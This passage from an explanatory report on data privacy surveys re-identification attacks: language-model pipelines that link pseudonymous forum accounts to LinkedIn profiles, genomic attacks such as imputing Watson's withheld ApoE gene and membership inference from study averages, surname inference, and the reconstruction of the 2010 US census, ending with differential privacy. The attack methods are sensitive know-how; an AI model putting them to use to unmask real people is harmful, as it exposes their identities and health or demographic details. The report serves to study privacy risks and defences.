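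| Decide whether to answer | Require a clear lead over second place | Use a model's confidence, or have a model rank the proposed matches |

In one test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew the correct matches because these users had linked to LinkedIn from their forum profiles. Before the test, a language model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers.

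*Precision* is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and *recall* is the share of people with a matching account whom the attacker correctly finds. At 99% precision, the new attack had a recall of 45.1%. A version of the Netflix attack, adapted to compare details such as employers, cities and programming languages, had a recall of 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from having models compare the candidates, as the search step alone had a recall of 4.4%.

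The Netflix method was designed for film ratings and does not suit this comparison well, so Lermen and colleagues ran another on film discussions from the forum site Reddit. They split each of 9,781 users into two artificial accounts, one with posts from the largest film forum and one with posts from five smaller ones. Both attacks received the same lists of films, estimated ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the new attack found 2.8% of users and the Netflix method found none. These figures are low partly because nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both accounts. At 90% precision, the new attack found 3.1% of users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

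A language model that could search the web needed even less preparation. Given edited summaries of 338 Hacker News users, it correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers also tried the method on real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some details. The model named 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged 9 of those names correct, but as with the two IMDb users, they had no list of real names to check against.

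These tests probably overstate how many people an attacker could find. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is not trying to hide, and may write more freely than someone who wants to stay anonymous. Two halves of one Reddit account are also likely to resemble each other more than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps separate. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that a careful attacker should make no more wrong guesses about ordinary users than about the users they tested.

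That argument is weaker when the person has no second account, since any guess is then wrong. Everyone in the main tests had one. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one search in 10,000 had a correct answer, a version of their attack could find about 9% of the people who had a match, with 90% of its guesses correct. That would require a wrong guess in no more than about one in a million of the searches without a correct answer, but they had tried only 5,000 such searches. If the true error rate were one in 5,000, only about 4% of the guesses would be right. The attack is therefore most convincing when the attacker already has reason to think a matching account exists, as a stalker or an employer might.

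### Old releases and new attacks

The Hacker News comparison shows roughly how much less safe a release can become without changing. Using the same posts, the adapted 2008 method found about one person in a thousand, while the 2026 method found nearly half. Someone who had tested those posts against the best-known attack of 2008 could reasonably have called them safe.

Outside information also accumulates. A Netflix subscriber who was impossible to identify in 2006 may have posted film reviews under their own name in 2012. Narayanan and Shmatikov also point out that once someone has linked a person to a Netflix record, that person cannot safely discuss the same films under a new pseudonym, because the record connects the pseudonym to their name.

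Publishers can do little about this afterwards. Ohm calls the usual practice "release-and-forget" because the data holder does not try to track the records after release. But tracking would not have let AOL delete other people's copies, and a developer cannot recall published model weights either. Websites that still control their users' posts have more options, such as limiting bulk downloads. Companies that run language models could try to block deanonymization requests, but Lermen and colleagues doubt this would work, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

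Looking back at their work, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) wrote in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* that "attacks only get better with time". They argued that data holders should have to show that nobody can link the data to individuals, rather than critics having to show that somebody can. A failed attack cannot meet that standard, however skilled the attacker, because a method that does not exist yet might succeed. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore wanted privacy to rest on provable guarantees.

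## Genomic data: facts inferred from what was left

A genome is harder to anonymise than a list of film ratings, because one part of it can predict another. Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion letters, nearly all of them the same in everyone. Genetic studies mostly record *SNPs* (single nucleotide polymorphisms), places where people commonly differ by one letter. The 2018 review *The development of large-scale de-identified biomedical databases in the age of genomics* notes that 30 to 80 SNPs can be enough to single a person out. A typical study records hundreds of thousands. Unlike taste in films, a genome hardly changes, so an old release still describes the same person.

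Narayanan, who had matched the Netflix records, later surveyed attacks on genetic data with the geneticist Yaniv Erlich. *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy* (Erlich and Narayanan, 2013) sorts the attacks by what the attacker learns: a masked part of a known person's DNA, a sensitive fact about that person, or the name behind an unknown genome.

### The gene that James Watson withheld

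James Watson, who worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, was one of the first people to make their own genome public. In 2008 he released all of it except the *ApoE* gene. One version of this gene, ApoE4, is the strongest and most consistent genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, according to Alzforum, a news site about Alzheimer's research.

Deleting the gene was not enough, because the rest of the genome still contained information about it. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so two variants that lie close together usually stay together for many generations. Geneticists call the resulting correlation *linkage disequilibrium*.

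Suppose a gene has a risk version and an ordinary version, and a SNP just beside it is either G or A. Researchers read both in 100 chromosomes:

| | G beside the gene | A beside the gene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk version | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Ordinary version | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A chromosome with G at the SNP has the risk version 90% of the time, and one with A only 2.5% of the time. Everyone has two copies of the chromosome. If someone deletes both the gene and the SNP from their published genome, a reader can only estimate from the general population, which gives a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance that the person carries at least one risk version. If they delete only the gene and the SNP shows two Gs, the chance is 1 − 0.1² = 99%. If it shows two As, the chance is about 5%.

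The usual measure of this correlation is

*r*² = *D*² / [*p*(1 − *p*) *q*(1 − *q*)],

where *p* and *q* are the shares of chromosomes with the risk version and with G, and *D* is the share with both, minus *pq*. Here *D* is 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.14, and *r*² is about 0.77 on a scale from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (each variant fully determines the other).

Geneticists routinely use such correlations to fill gaps in their data. They compare the letters on either side of a gap with a collection of more complete genomes, find the stretches that match best, and copy the missing letters from them. In *On Jim Watson's APOE status*, Nyholt, Yu and Visscher (2009) showed that the gap in Watson's genome could be filled this way, because the published version still included the SNPs on either side of the missing gene. The genome's publishers then removed about two million letters around the gene.

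How wide such a gap must be depends on whose genome it is. Alzforum reports that many variants near ApoE have strong links to ApoE4, at least in people of European ancestry like Watson. In a sample from Algeria, *Impact of APOE gene polymorphisms on the lipid profile* found *r*² values below 0.16 for two neighbouring SNPs. With the frequencies in that sample, even a link as weak as an *r*² of 0.16 would mean that the rarer letter at one of the SNPs raised the chance of ApoE4 on that chromosome from about 10% to about 45%.

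Anyone who deletes a fact therefore has to know what else predicts it. For Watson's genome, the predictors that could be identified depended on the reference genomes available at the time, and larger collections can expose correlations that smaller ones miss. Developers who try to remove a fact from a language model similarly have to know which related facts predict it.

### Finding one person in a group average

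Many genetic studies compare people with a disease to people without it. To protect participants, researchers often published only averages, such as the share of each group's chromosomes that had a given letter at each SNP. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that such averages could reveal whether a particular person was in the group. If everyone in the group has the disease, this membership inference also reveals a diagnosis.

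The attacker needs the person's SNPs, the group's averages and the averages for a similar reference population. At SNP *j*, let *Y*ⱼ be the share of the person's own two letters that are, say, G, which can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Let *M*ⱼ be the share of G in the group and *Pop*ⱼ the share in the reference population. The distance statistic is

*D*ⱼ = |*Y*ⱼ − *Pop*ⱼ| − |*Y*ⱼ − *M*ⱼ|.

It is positive when the person is closer to the group than to the reference population. If G has a share of 0.50 in the reference population and 0.51 in the group, and the person has two Gs, then *D*ⱼ is 0.50 − 0.49 = 0.01. A single value like this means almost nothing, since the group could differ by that much through chance. Homer and colleagues therefore combined all *s* SNPs:

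*T* = mean(*D*) / (SD(*D*) / √*s*),

where SD is the standard deviation. A large positive *T* suggests that the person is in the group.

In a group of 1,000 people, one person's presence moves the group's average at a SNP towards their own letter by 0.0005 if both letters are equally common and the person has two copies of one of them. The chance make-up of the group typically moves the average by about 0.011, 22 times as much. The weak signals still add up because chance pushes the average towards the person's letter at some SNPs and away from it at others, while the person's contribution always pushes it towards their letter. Averaged over 50,000 independent SNPs of this kind, the chance effects largely cancel out and leave a typical error of about 0.00005. The person's contribution is still 0.0005, ten times as large.

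With *N* people in the group, this simplified calculation gives a *T* of about √(2*s*/*N*). Doubling the size of the group therefore gives no extra protection if the study also records twice as many SNPs.

Homer and colleagues were mainly interested in forensics and tested the method on DNA mixed in a laboratory. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, it identified every contributor with no false positives, even when each had supplied well under 1% of the DNA. It worked about as well with 50,000 SNPs as with 500,000. In mixtures of only two people, it also identified the contributors' parents and children, so an attacker might be able to use a relative's DNA instead of the target's.

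The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded in 2008 by moving such averages from open websites to *controlled access*, which requires researchers to apply for the data. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, also tightened access, according to *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* (2009).

### How reliable the test was

Homer's team had tested only people who were in the mixture or the reference group. Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, tested people who were in neither, using data from a breast cancer study. They calculated averages for 1,045 women with cancer and 1,042 without, and held back 200 others. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of outsiders, the test wrongly placed 69% of the 200 in one of the groups.

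Linkage disequilibrium was a large part of the reason. Chance deviations at neighbouring SNPs tend to go in the same direction, so they cancel out more slowly than the formula assumes. The correlation that revealed Watson's gene thus made this attack less reliable. When Braun and colleagues used only 50,000 widely spaced SNPs, false alarms fell to 21%, and the test still correctly identified 96% of the women who were in the groups. But it wrongly flagged more than half of another sample of Americans of European descent, apparently because their ancestry differed enough to distort the results.

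Even a 21% error rate makes the test nearly useless for searching a large population. If one candidate in 1,000 had taken part in the study, only about one in 220 of the people the test flagged would be a participant.

An employer who already knows that a woman took part only has to work out whether she was in the cancer group, which is much easier. The test got this right for 2,083 of the 2,087 participants. Braun and colleagues had shown that the published false-alarm rate was wrong, but not that the averages were safe. Members and outsiders still had clearly different scores, and the researchers warned that a better method might tell the two groups apart.

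In 2018 NIH reopened access to the averages for most of its studies. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, explained that NIH knew of no case outside research in which someone had used the averages to identify a participant, although scientists had continued to publish such results in journals. NIH kept extra protection for sensitive studies, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatising traits. The lack of known cases is weak evidence, since an employer who ran the attack would be unlikely to announce it and the participant might never find out. A better argument for reopening access was that the attacker needed the target's DNA profile, or a close relative's, and few people had one.

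Later methods have weakened that argument. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* (2021) describes attacks that need no DNA from the target. They use a group's averages to infer that a member has a rare run of 50 or more SNPs, which is almost enough to identify that person or a close relative. If the same rare run appears in two databases, the same person or family probably contributed to both.

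*Beacon Reconstruction Attack* (2025) reconstructs genomes from the summary statistics of *beacons*, services that let researchers query a genetic dataset without seeing anyone's record. Other researchers have rebuilt individual records from census tables in much the same way. Researchers now also merge many people's DNA into shared maps called *pangenome graphs*. To test whether someone could match a disguised stretch of a graph to a known person, *Privacy-preserving pangenome graphs* (2026) adds up −log *f* for every variant the two share, where *f* is the variant's frequency. A variant with a frequency of one in 1,000 counts about ten times as much as one with a frequency of one half, just as rare films counted for more in the Netflix attack.

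NIH has since asked for comments on a draft of stronger rules. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, the draft lists which types of human data require controlled access.

### A surname from the Y chromosome

Attackers can also start with a genome and look for its owner's name. In most societies, fathers pass both their surname and their Y chromosome to their sons, so men with similar Y chromosomes often share a surname. Hobby genealogists record surnames and Y-chromosome data in public databases, which some adoptees and children of anonymous sperm donors used to find their biological fathers. In *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference*, Gymrek, McGuire and colleagues (2013) later tested how well this method worked on research data.

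At certain places on the Y chromosome, a short piece of DNA repeats several times, and the number of repeats varies between families. Gymrek and colleagues searched two free databases, containing about 135,000 records, for the repeat counts of 911 men whose surnames they knew. They estimated that the search would give the right surname for about 12% of white American men, a wrong one for 5%, and no answer for 83%. The men in the test had all used genealogy services, so the estimate applies mainly to the middle and upper classes, who use these services most.

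Knowing a man's surname greatly narrows the search for him. In Gymrek's simulations, state and year of birth typically left at least 60,000 candidates, and adding the surname left a median of 12. Figures from Erlich and Narayanan give a similar result. Singling out one of 310 million Americans takes 28.2 bits of information. Sex provides 1 bit, state 5 and year of birth 6.3, which leaves 15.9 bits, or about 60,000 people. A surname provides up to another 12.9 bits, which can reduce that to about eight people.

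Gymrek and colleagues first tried this on three men whose genomes were already public under their own names. The search failed for two of them but returned the correct surname for the third, the geneticist Craig Venter. Online public records listed only two men with that surname who lived in California and were born in 1946, and he was one of them.

Gymrek and colleagues then turned to Utah families whose DNA had been published without names. From the ten male genomes with the most complete repeat counts, they recovered five surnames, then used obituaries, family trees and the published ages to identify three whole families. Nearly 50 people lost their anonymity, including women, who have no Y chromosome. Identifying each family took one person three to seven hours. No one contacted the families to confirm the matches, but the number of children, the birth order of sons and daughters, and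 the state of residence all fitted. For each family, they estimated a less than one in 100,000 chance that any unrelated Utah family would fit as well.

This success rate is far above 12%, probably because many people in Utah research their ancestry and families there are large. NIH moved the participants' ages to a secure site. Deleting the repeat counts as well would not have protected participants for long. Gymrek and colleagues expected that researchers would eventually be able to infer the counts from SNPs elsewhere on the Y chromosome, as Nyholt and colleagues had done for Watson's deleted data using neighbouring SNPs.

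### Distant cousins in a public database

By 2018, more than 15 million people had bought home DNA tests, and many had uploaded their results to websites that find relatives. These sites compare hundreds of thousands of SNPs across all chromosomes, so they work for women as well as men. Two people who share long identical stretches of DNA probably inherited them from a common ancestor, and the total length suggests how closely the two people are related.

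Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018), in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, analysed the DNA of 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests. They projected that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. The figure was 46% in an earlier version of the study, which covered 600,000 people.

A third cousin shares great-great-grandparents with the target, and the two may never have met. The searcher still has to work through the cousin's family tree. The earlier version estimates how quickly ordinary facts about the target shorten the list:

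| What the searcher knows | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|
| Only the match with the cousin | 850 |
| Also where the target lives, to within 100 miles | 369 |
| Also the target's age, to within ten years | 33 |
| Also the target's sex | 16 to 17 |

Knowing the exact year of birth, which US health privacy rules allow researchers to publish, narrows the search to one or two candidates. These estimates assume the searcher can find complete family records, and finding them is often the slowest part of the search. In the best-known case, investigators uploaded DNA from the crimes of the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer in California, to the website GEDmatch and found a distant cousin of his. Five genealogists then took four months to trace the killer.

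Other searches are much faster. According to The Scientist, Erlich and colleagues took only hours to identify a woman who had given her DNA anonymously to the 1000 Genomes Project, a public research collection. CeCe Moore, a genealogist who works on criminal cases, objected that real cases are harder than the study suggests. Her objection is a good reason to treat 60% as the share of people for whom a search could begin, rather than the share whom an investigator could name.

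A DNA database can include a relative of nearly everyone in a population even if it contains only a small share of that population. Suppose a person has 200 third cousins and 2% of the population, chosen at random, have uploaded their DNA. The chance that none of the 200 is in the database is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. In Erlich's more detailed model, the necessary coverage was also about 2%. For Americans of European descent, this would take a database of about three million people, according to Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*.

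Research institutions can still make such searches harder. *A decade of research on genetic privacy* (2025), a review by a US research centre, judges the present risk in properly maintained databases to be "not significant", though not trivial. It describes how All of Us, a US health research programme, made locations less precise and randomised collection dates for 329,084 participants. These changes make it harder to narrow a list of candidates, but they do not affect any records that a participant's cousins have in GEDmatch. Erlich and colleagues proposed that testing companies add a digital signature to customers' files, so that genealogy sites could refuse files made from research data or crime-scene samples. The proposal depends on every large site checking the signatures, which participants cannot control.

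A person's DNA can also expose a relative's health information without anyone searching for a name. *My sister's keeper* (Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2008) used one sibling's DNA to predict another's and was right 91.9% of the time at SNPs where the first sibling had two copies of the common letter. Much of that accuracy comes from how common the letter is. If it is on 90% of chromosomes, 81% of people have two copies, and knowing that a sibling does raises the figure only to about 90%. For rarer variants, a relative's DNA can reveal far more. A parent with two copies of ApoE4 passes one to every child, so if that parent publishes the result, everyone who knows the family learns that the children have it too, even if the children have never been tested.

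## The 2010 US census rebuilt from its own tables

Census offices have long relied on counts to protect people's privacy, as genetic researchers hoped averages would. They ask everyone in the country about age, sex, race and household, keep each person's answers secret, and publish only the counts. After the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics, nearly 500 for every resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used about 3% of these statistics to rebuild a record for every person counted. They proved that 97 million of the rebuilt records matched the bureau's secret ones. The researchers all worked on the study as employees or contractors of the bureau.

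### Five totals for four companies

Exact totals can give away the records behind them when the totals overlap. Dwork and colleagues, in *An American privacy emergency* (2026), show this with an invented county that has two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Each town has one brewery and one bottling company. The statistical office may not reveal how many people any one company employs, so it publishes only totals that cover two companies. Dwork and colleagues leave the totals as letters, but suppose they are these:

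| Total | Companies covered | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both companies in North Bend | 20 |
| B | Both companies in South Bend | 34 |
| C | Both breweries | 39 |
| D | Both bottling companies | 15 |
| E | Both publicly owned companies (the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler) | 23 |

C and E add up to 62. That sum counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend company once. The South Bend companies have 34 employees between them, which leaves 28 for two copies of the North Bend brewery, so it has 14 employees. The rest follows by subtraction:

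- North Bend bottler: 20 − 14 = 6
- South Bend brewery: 39 − 14 = 25
- South Bend bottler: 23 − 14 = 9

Total D adds no information, because it always equals A + B − C. Publishing total E with the others reveals how many employees each of the four companies has. Without E, the North Bend brewery could have had any number of employees from 6 to 19. An official who checked E by itself would have seen a harmless total of two companies.

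Dwork and colleagues conclude that an office needs to add *noise*, meaning small random changes, to its figures. If the office had published E as 25, the same steps would have given the brewery 15 employees, and a reader who knew about the noise could not have trusted that answer. But the example is a stronger argument against exact totals than for noise in particular, because rounding would also have helped. If the office had rounded every total to the nearest five, the brewery could have had anywhere from 12 to 18 employees.

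### How large the errors must be

In their 2003 paper on reconstruction attacks, Dinur and Nissim worked out how much error it takes to stop one. Suppose each of *n* people has a secret that is either yes or no. An office will say how many people in any group have a yes, and each answer is wrong by at most *m*. An attacker who collects the answers for every possible group can work out everyone's secret with at most

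4*m*

mistakes, however large *n* is.

In the proof, the attacker picks any list of secrets that fits all the answers to within *m*. Some people whose secret is yes may be listed as no. The true count of yes secrets in this group is its full size, and the attacker's count is zero. Both counts are within *m* of the same published answer, so the group has at most 2*m* people. The same argument limits the opposite mistake to 2*m* people, so the attacker gets at most 4*m* secrets wrong. With 1,000 people and answers that are off by no more than 10, the attacker gets at least 960 secrets right. If the answers are exact, the attacker gets all of them right.

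No office answers questions about every possible group, since 1,000 people form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Later, more efficient versions of the attack still recover nearly everyone's data if the errors are much smaller than √*n*, which is 1,000 for a million people. The result holds for errors from any source, including rounding and noise. To be safe, an office has to publish fewer figures or accept larger errors.

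### One set of answers under two rules

The Census Bureau published the 2010 answers as lists of individual records and as tables. For the lists, it released only a 10% sample, reduced the detail of some answers, and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. The tables covered everyone and went down to the *census block*, the smallest unit on the bureau's maps. About 6.2 million blocks were inhabited, some by only one person.

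Reconstructing the record of a census block's only resident takes no mathematics. Abowd and colleagues found such a block in South Dakota. Three of its tables, read together, describe the resident as a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29.

For larger blocks, they turned the tables into equations. Let *x*ᵣ be the number of residents with a particular combination *r* of sex, age, race and ethnicity. Each published count *T* is then a sum,

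*T* = Σ *x*ᵣ,

over all the combinations that belong in that count, and every *x*ᵣ must be a whole number of zero or more. The team took 34 of the 180 sets of tables, which contain about 5 billion independent figures for the blocks and larger areas with residents, or 16 per person. Commercial optimisation software then searched each area for numbers that satisfied all the equations at once.

Much of the reconstruction came from two tables that together give the exact number of men and women in each block in 38 age groups, so the software only had to find each person's race and ethnicity. In one Alabama block with 16 residents, the tables show a single man aged 67 to 69. Another table, which lists the block's white residents by sex and age, includes a man in that age group, and a third shows that nobody in the block is Hispanic. Anyone who knows of a man that age living in the block can therefore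 learn his recorded race and ethnicity.

A solution is only useful to an attacker if no other solution fits. The team therefore ran a second calculation to find how much two sets of records could differ while both reproducing every published figure. Where the answer was zero, only one set of records could be correct, and the attacker would know this without seeing any secret data. This was true of 70% of inhabited blocks. These blocks have an average of 22 people, so they contain only 97 million residents, or 31% of the population. Nationwide, at most 20% of the rebuilt records could have been wrong.

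As with total E, each extra table narrowed the possibilities. An earlier run without two of the tables on race had found a single solution for 83 million people. Adding those two tables left a single solution for another 14 million.

Here, a rebuilt record is "correct" if it matches the bureau's internal file by age group, not exact age, and "wrong" if it doesn't. The bureau had already altered some answers in that file. Compared with people's original answers, 92% of the rebuilt records were right by age group but only 47% by exact age.

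### Swapped households

The alteration was *swapping*, which exchanges the locations of two households. Suppose the Lims are the only Asian family in their block. The bureau might swap them with a white family of the same size in another town, so the tables count each family in the other's block. Someone who looked for the Lims in the tables would then find no match or draw the wrong conclusion. Any record might have been moved, so the bureau hoped nobody could be sure of a match.

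To test this, Abowd and colleagues had to attach names to the rebuilt records, as Sweeney had done with the Cambridge voter list. They tried two lists of names, addresses, sexes and ages. The first combined databases that the bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. Only 37% of its entries agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age group, so it represented a poorly informed attacker. The second came from the census itself and represented a very well-informed attacker. When an entry matched a rebuilt record, the team added that record's race and ethnicity to the entry and checked them against the person's original answers.

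They paid most attention to people who met three conditions:

- They lived in a block with only one possible solution.
- Nobody else in the block had the same sex and age group.
- Their race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination in the block.

About 3.4 million people met all three. With the better list, the attack gave an answer for 2.4 million of them. With the commercial list, it gave 587,000 answers. In both cases, 95% of the answers were right.

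The remaining 950,000 people on the better list had no matching record, probably because swapping had moved theirs elsewhere. Swapping thus protected more than a quarter of the most exposed people but hardly protected the others. Deniability works only if an attacker has good reason to doubt a match. After swapping, 96% of all records, and even 74% of those in blocks with fewer than ten residents, still agreed with the original answers.

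Swapping more households would not have solved the problem without an unreasonable loss of accuracy. When the team swapped half of all households, the attack was still right 78% of the time about the most exposed people, and most of the statistics were far less accurate than with the method the bureau later chose for 2020.

### Chance, inference and disclosure

The bureau had released earlier versions of these results from 2019, and several researchers doubted that they showed a real attack. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who study historical populations, objected in 2022 that the bureau had not compared its results with what chance alone would produce. In a large block, a made-up record of a 30-year-old woman will often match a real resident. They simulated such matches and found that chance would produce most of the bureau's successes.

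The computer scientist Paul Francis argued that the attack was no better than ordinary inference. Someone who assumes each person has the most common race and ethnicity in their block will usually be right, even with the noisier 2020 data. Francis did not see this as a privacy failure, since people use a census to learn what neighbourhoods are like.

Krishnamurty Muralidhar, partly in work with Josep Domingo-Ferrer, raised two further doubts. Many different sets of records might fit the same tables, in which case an attacker could not tell which was real. Rebuilding a record is also easier than finding out whose it is.

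For the population as a whole, the figures from Abowd and colleagues support Francis's argument. With the better list, the attack was right for 77.9% of the people it matched, and guessing the most common race and ethnicity in the block was right for 76.6%. With the commercial list, guessing did better than the attack, at 45.9% against 41.2%.

Abowd and colleagues reply that these averages mix inferences that depend on a person's own census answers with inferences that don't, and they count only the first kind as breaches. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified only as white in the 2020 census. A stranger can therefore guess with some confidence that a woman who lives there is white, and could do so even if she had never filled in the form. In a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, guessing that everyone is white is right for nine people but wrong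 for the Asian resident. If the tables reveal that resident's race, it is because the resident answered the census.

The attack was right in 95% of its answers about these 3.4 million people, compared with 2.5% for guessing the majority and 20% for guessing at random in proportion to the block's make-up. It also did better for a larger group, the about 24 million people who lived in blocks with fewer than 100 residents and differed from the local majority. More than half of its answers about them were right, at least 32 percentage points better than proportional guessing.

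Abowd and colleagues also dispute Ruggles and Van Riper's calculation, which let many made-up records match the same real person. In Abowd and colleagues' own matching, each record could count only once. Their proof that 97 million records have no alternative resolves Muralidhar's first doubt for those records, but not for the rest. The tests with names partly resolve the second.

The comparison still makes the attack look somewhat better than it is. The researchers chose people who differ from the majority, so guessing the majority always fails for them, and the 20% from proportional guessing is the fairer baseline. Even that is probably too low, because an attacker who has someone's name can often guess their ethnicity from it, and Abowd and colleagues did not allow for this. They also used the original answers to identify the people who differed from their neighbours. An outsider would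 have to identify them from the rebuilt records, and swapping had put some of those in the wrong block, so the 95% does not directly measure how often an outsider would be right. None of these problems seems large enough to explain the 75-point gap between 20% and 95%.

The harm the attack could do is harder to determine. With the commercial list, which is closer to what a real attacker would have had, the attack correctly exposed about 560,000 of the most vulnerable people. Many of them would not mind, since neighbours often know each other's race. Abowd and colleagues answer that the same method could reveal whether a couple is in a same-sex marriage, a child is adopted or a household has more people than its lease allows. This is plausible because the bureau also published tables about households, but the researchers did not test it.

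The critics have not justified the bureau's original reasoning, which wrongly assumed that changing the format of the data would protect it. The bureau considered its full list of records too revealing to publish, but it published much of the same information as tables, with weaker safeguards. An AI developer would make a similar mistake by assuming that nobody can recover a model's training texts because its weights are only numbers.

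### The noise added in 2020

For the 2020 census, the bureau replaced swapping with a system that adds random noise to achieve differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues applied this system to the 2010 answers and repeated their attack on the 3.4 million most exposed people, using the better list of names.

| Protection applied to the 2010 answers | People for whom the attack gave an answer | Answers that were right |
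|---|---|---|
| None | 3,364,000 | 100% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 3,194,000 | 97.4% |
| Swapping as the bureau did it in 2010 | 2,418,000 | 95.2% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 2,014,000 | 77.9% |
| Noise as in 2020 | 671,000 | 21.8% |

With the 2020 noise, the attack did little better than proportional guessing. The 5% test gave weaker protection than the 2010 swapping because it did not target small blocks, whereas the bureau had concentrated its 2010 swaps on households that stood out.

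The noise made the data less accurate, especially for small places such as a single street or hamlet. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 8% of the rebuilt records still agreed with the original answers, compared with 76% in blocks with 1,000 or more. Voting districts combine many blocks, so the errors partly cancel out, and Abowd and colleagues cite research that found the data accurate enough for drawing districts.

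The bureau also considered *suppression*, the method of leaving out risky figures that it had used in 1980. The 1980 rules would have removed up to 88% of the block-level tables that states use to draw voting districts. They still would not have guaranteed protection, because they hid small counts but left in other counts that a reader could use to work them out by subtraction.

### The 2026 ban on noise

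On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce reversed the bureau's choice with an order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26). The order bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise in any statistical product. They should instead use *coarsening*, which includes rounding, grouping and giving ranges, with suppression as a last resort. The ban also prevents a return to the 2010 methods, because the Census Bureau classes swapping as noise.

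The order's main stated aims are accuracy and objectivity. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about whether the statistics were accurate and trustworthy. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that George Cook, the bureau's acting director, told statisticians in August that the bureau would publish "more or less what it's collected". Another argument at the meeting was that readers can see where an office has grouped or withheld figures but cannot see noise. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?* (2026), supporters also find the older methods easier to understand.

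The point about visibility is partly fair, because a reader can't tell which figures in a table have changed, and a small town may have no other source. But it applies better to swapping, because the bureau kept the swapping rate secret. For the 2020 system, the bureau published the code and noise settings so that researchers could estimate the errors.

Dwork and colleagues, who include Abowd, expect the order to produce less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. They also see a political motive. The Center for Renewing America, founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, had complained that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. US law makes it a crime to publish census data that identifies individuals. The complaint is good evidence of what one group of supporters wanted, but weaker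 evidence of why the department acted, because the order does not mention citizenship.

Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) also criticises the department for overriding its statisticians and putting the order into effect immediately, without public comment. APDU, an association of data users, argues in its briefing *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that noise often gives more accurate data than rounding does. It adds that even critics of the 2020 method worry about losing information on neighbourhoods and rural communities.

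Hart reports that the bureau has kept its standard for confidentiality and still considers it unacceptable for anyone to rebuild and identify individual answers. To meet that standard without noise, the bureau will have to publish less detail. Michael Hawes, a bureau official who chaired the August meeting and had worked on the census attack with Abowd, said, "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable." He also said that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality is a policy decision. This is a reasonable defence of the department's right to choose, since mathematics cannot determine how much privacy a country should give up for better statistics. But it is less convincing as a reason to ban a whole class of methods for every product, because the best method depends on the data.

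The line between permitted and forbidden methods is also unclear. According to Hart, the bureau may still use probabilistic rounding, except in the 2030 census. This method might, for example, round 23 up to 25 60% of the time and down to 20 the other 40%. It changes figures randomly, as noise does, but the bureau counts it as coarsening.

The order first disrupted the American Community Survey, a yearly survey on subjects such as income, housing and education. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) left the release date for the 2025 results open while it looked for methods that complied with the order. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order for the delay. The results came out on 29 October, and Census State Data Centers (2026) described them as the survey's first data under the new policy. These one-year figures cover only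 places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a less detailed set, so they are little help in judging how the policy will affect small communities. On 4 December the Census Bureau said it was working towards releasing the survey's five-year figures, which also cover much smaller areas, in January 2027.

The bureau expects the survey to comply fully by 2029. The bureau is still looking for a way to protect its County Business Patterns, the statistics Dwork and colleagues modelled their brewery example on. It will keep adding noise to some employment statistics for now, because its contracts with the states that supply the data require it.

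The bureau plans to publish a trial dataset for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for comments. A new administration could still revoke the order before the count, as NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) points out. The Trump administration has also proposed removing the questions on race and ethnicity, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* (2026). Without those answers, an attack like Abowd's could not reveal anyone's race or ethnicity, but exact tables could still expose people's ages and family relationships.

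## Differential privacy and certified unlearning

The rules from k-anonymity to t-closeness all depended on a guess about what an attacker might know. *Differential privacy*, the method used to add noise to the 2020 census, limits how much any one person's data can affect the published results, whatever an attacker knows.

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it by comparing two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one of them includes an extra person. A procedure *K* that involves some randomness is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

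Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

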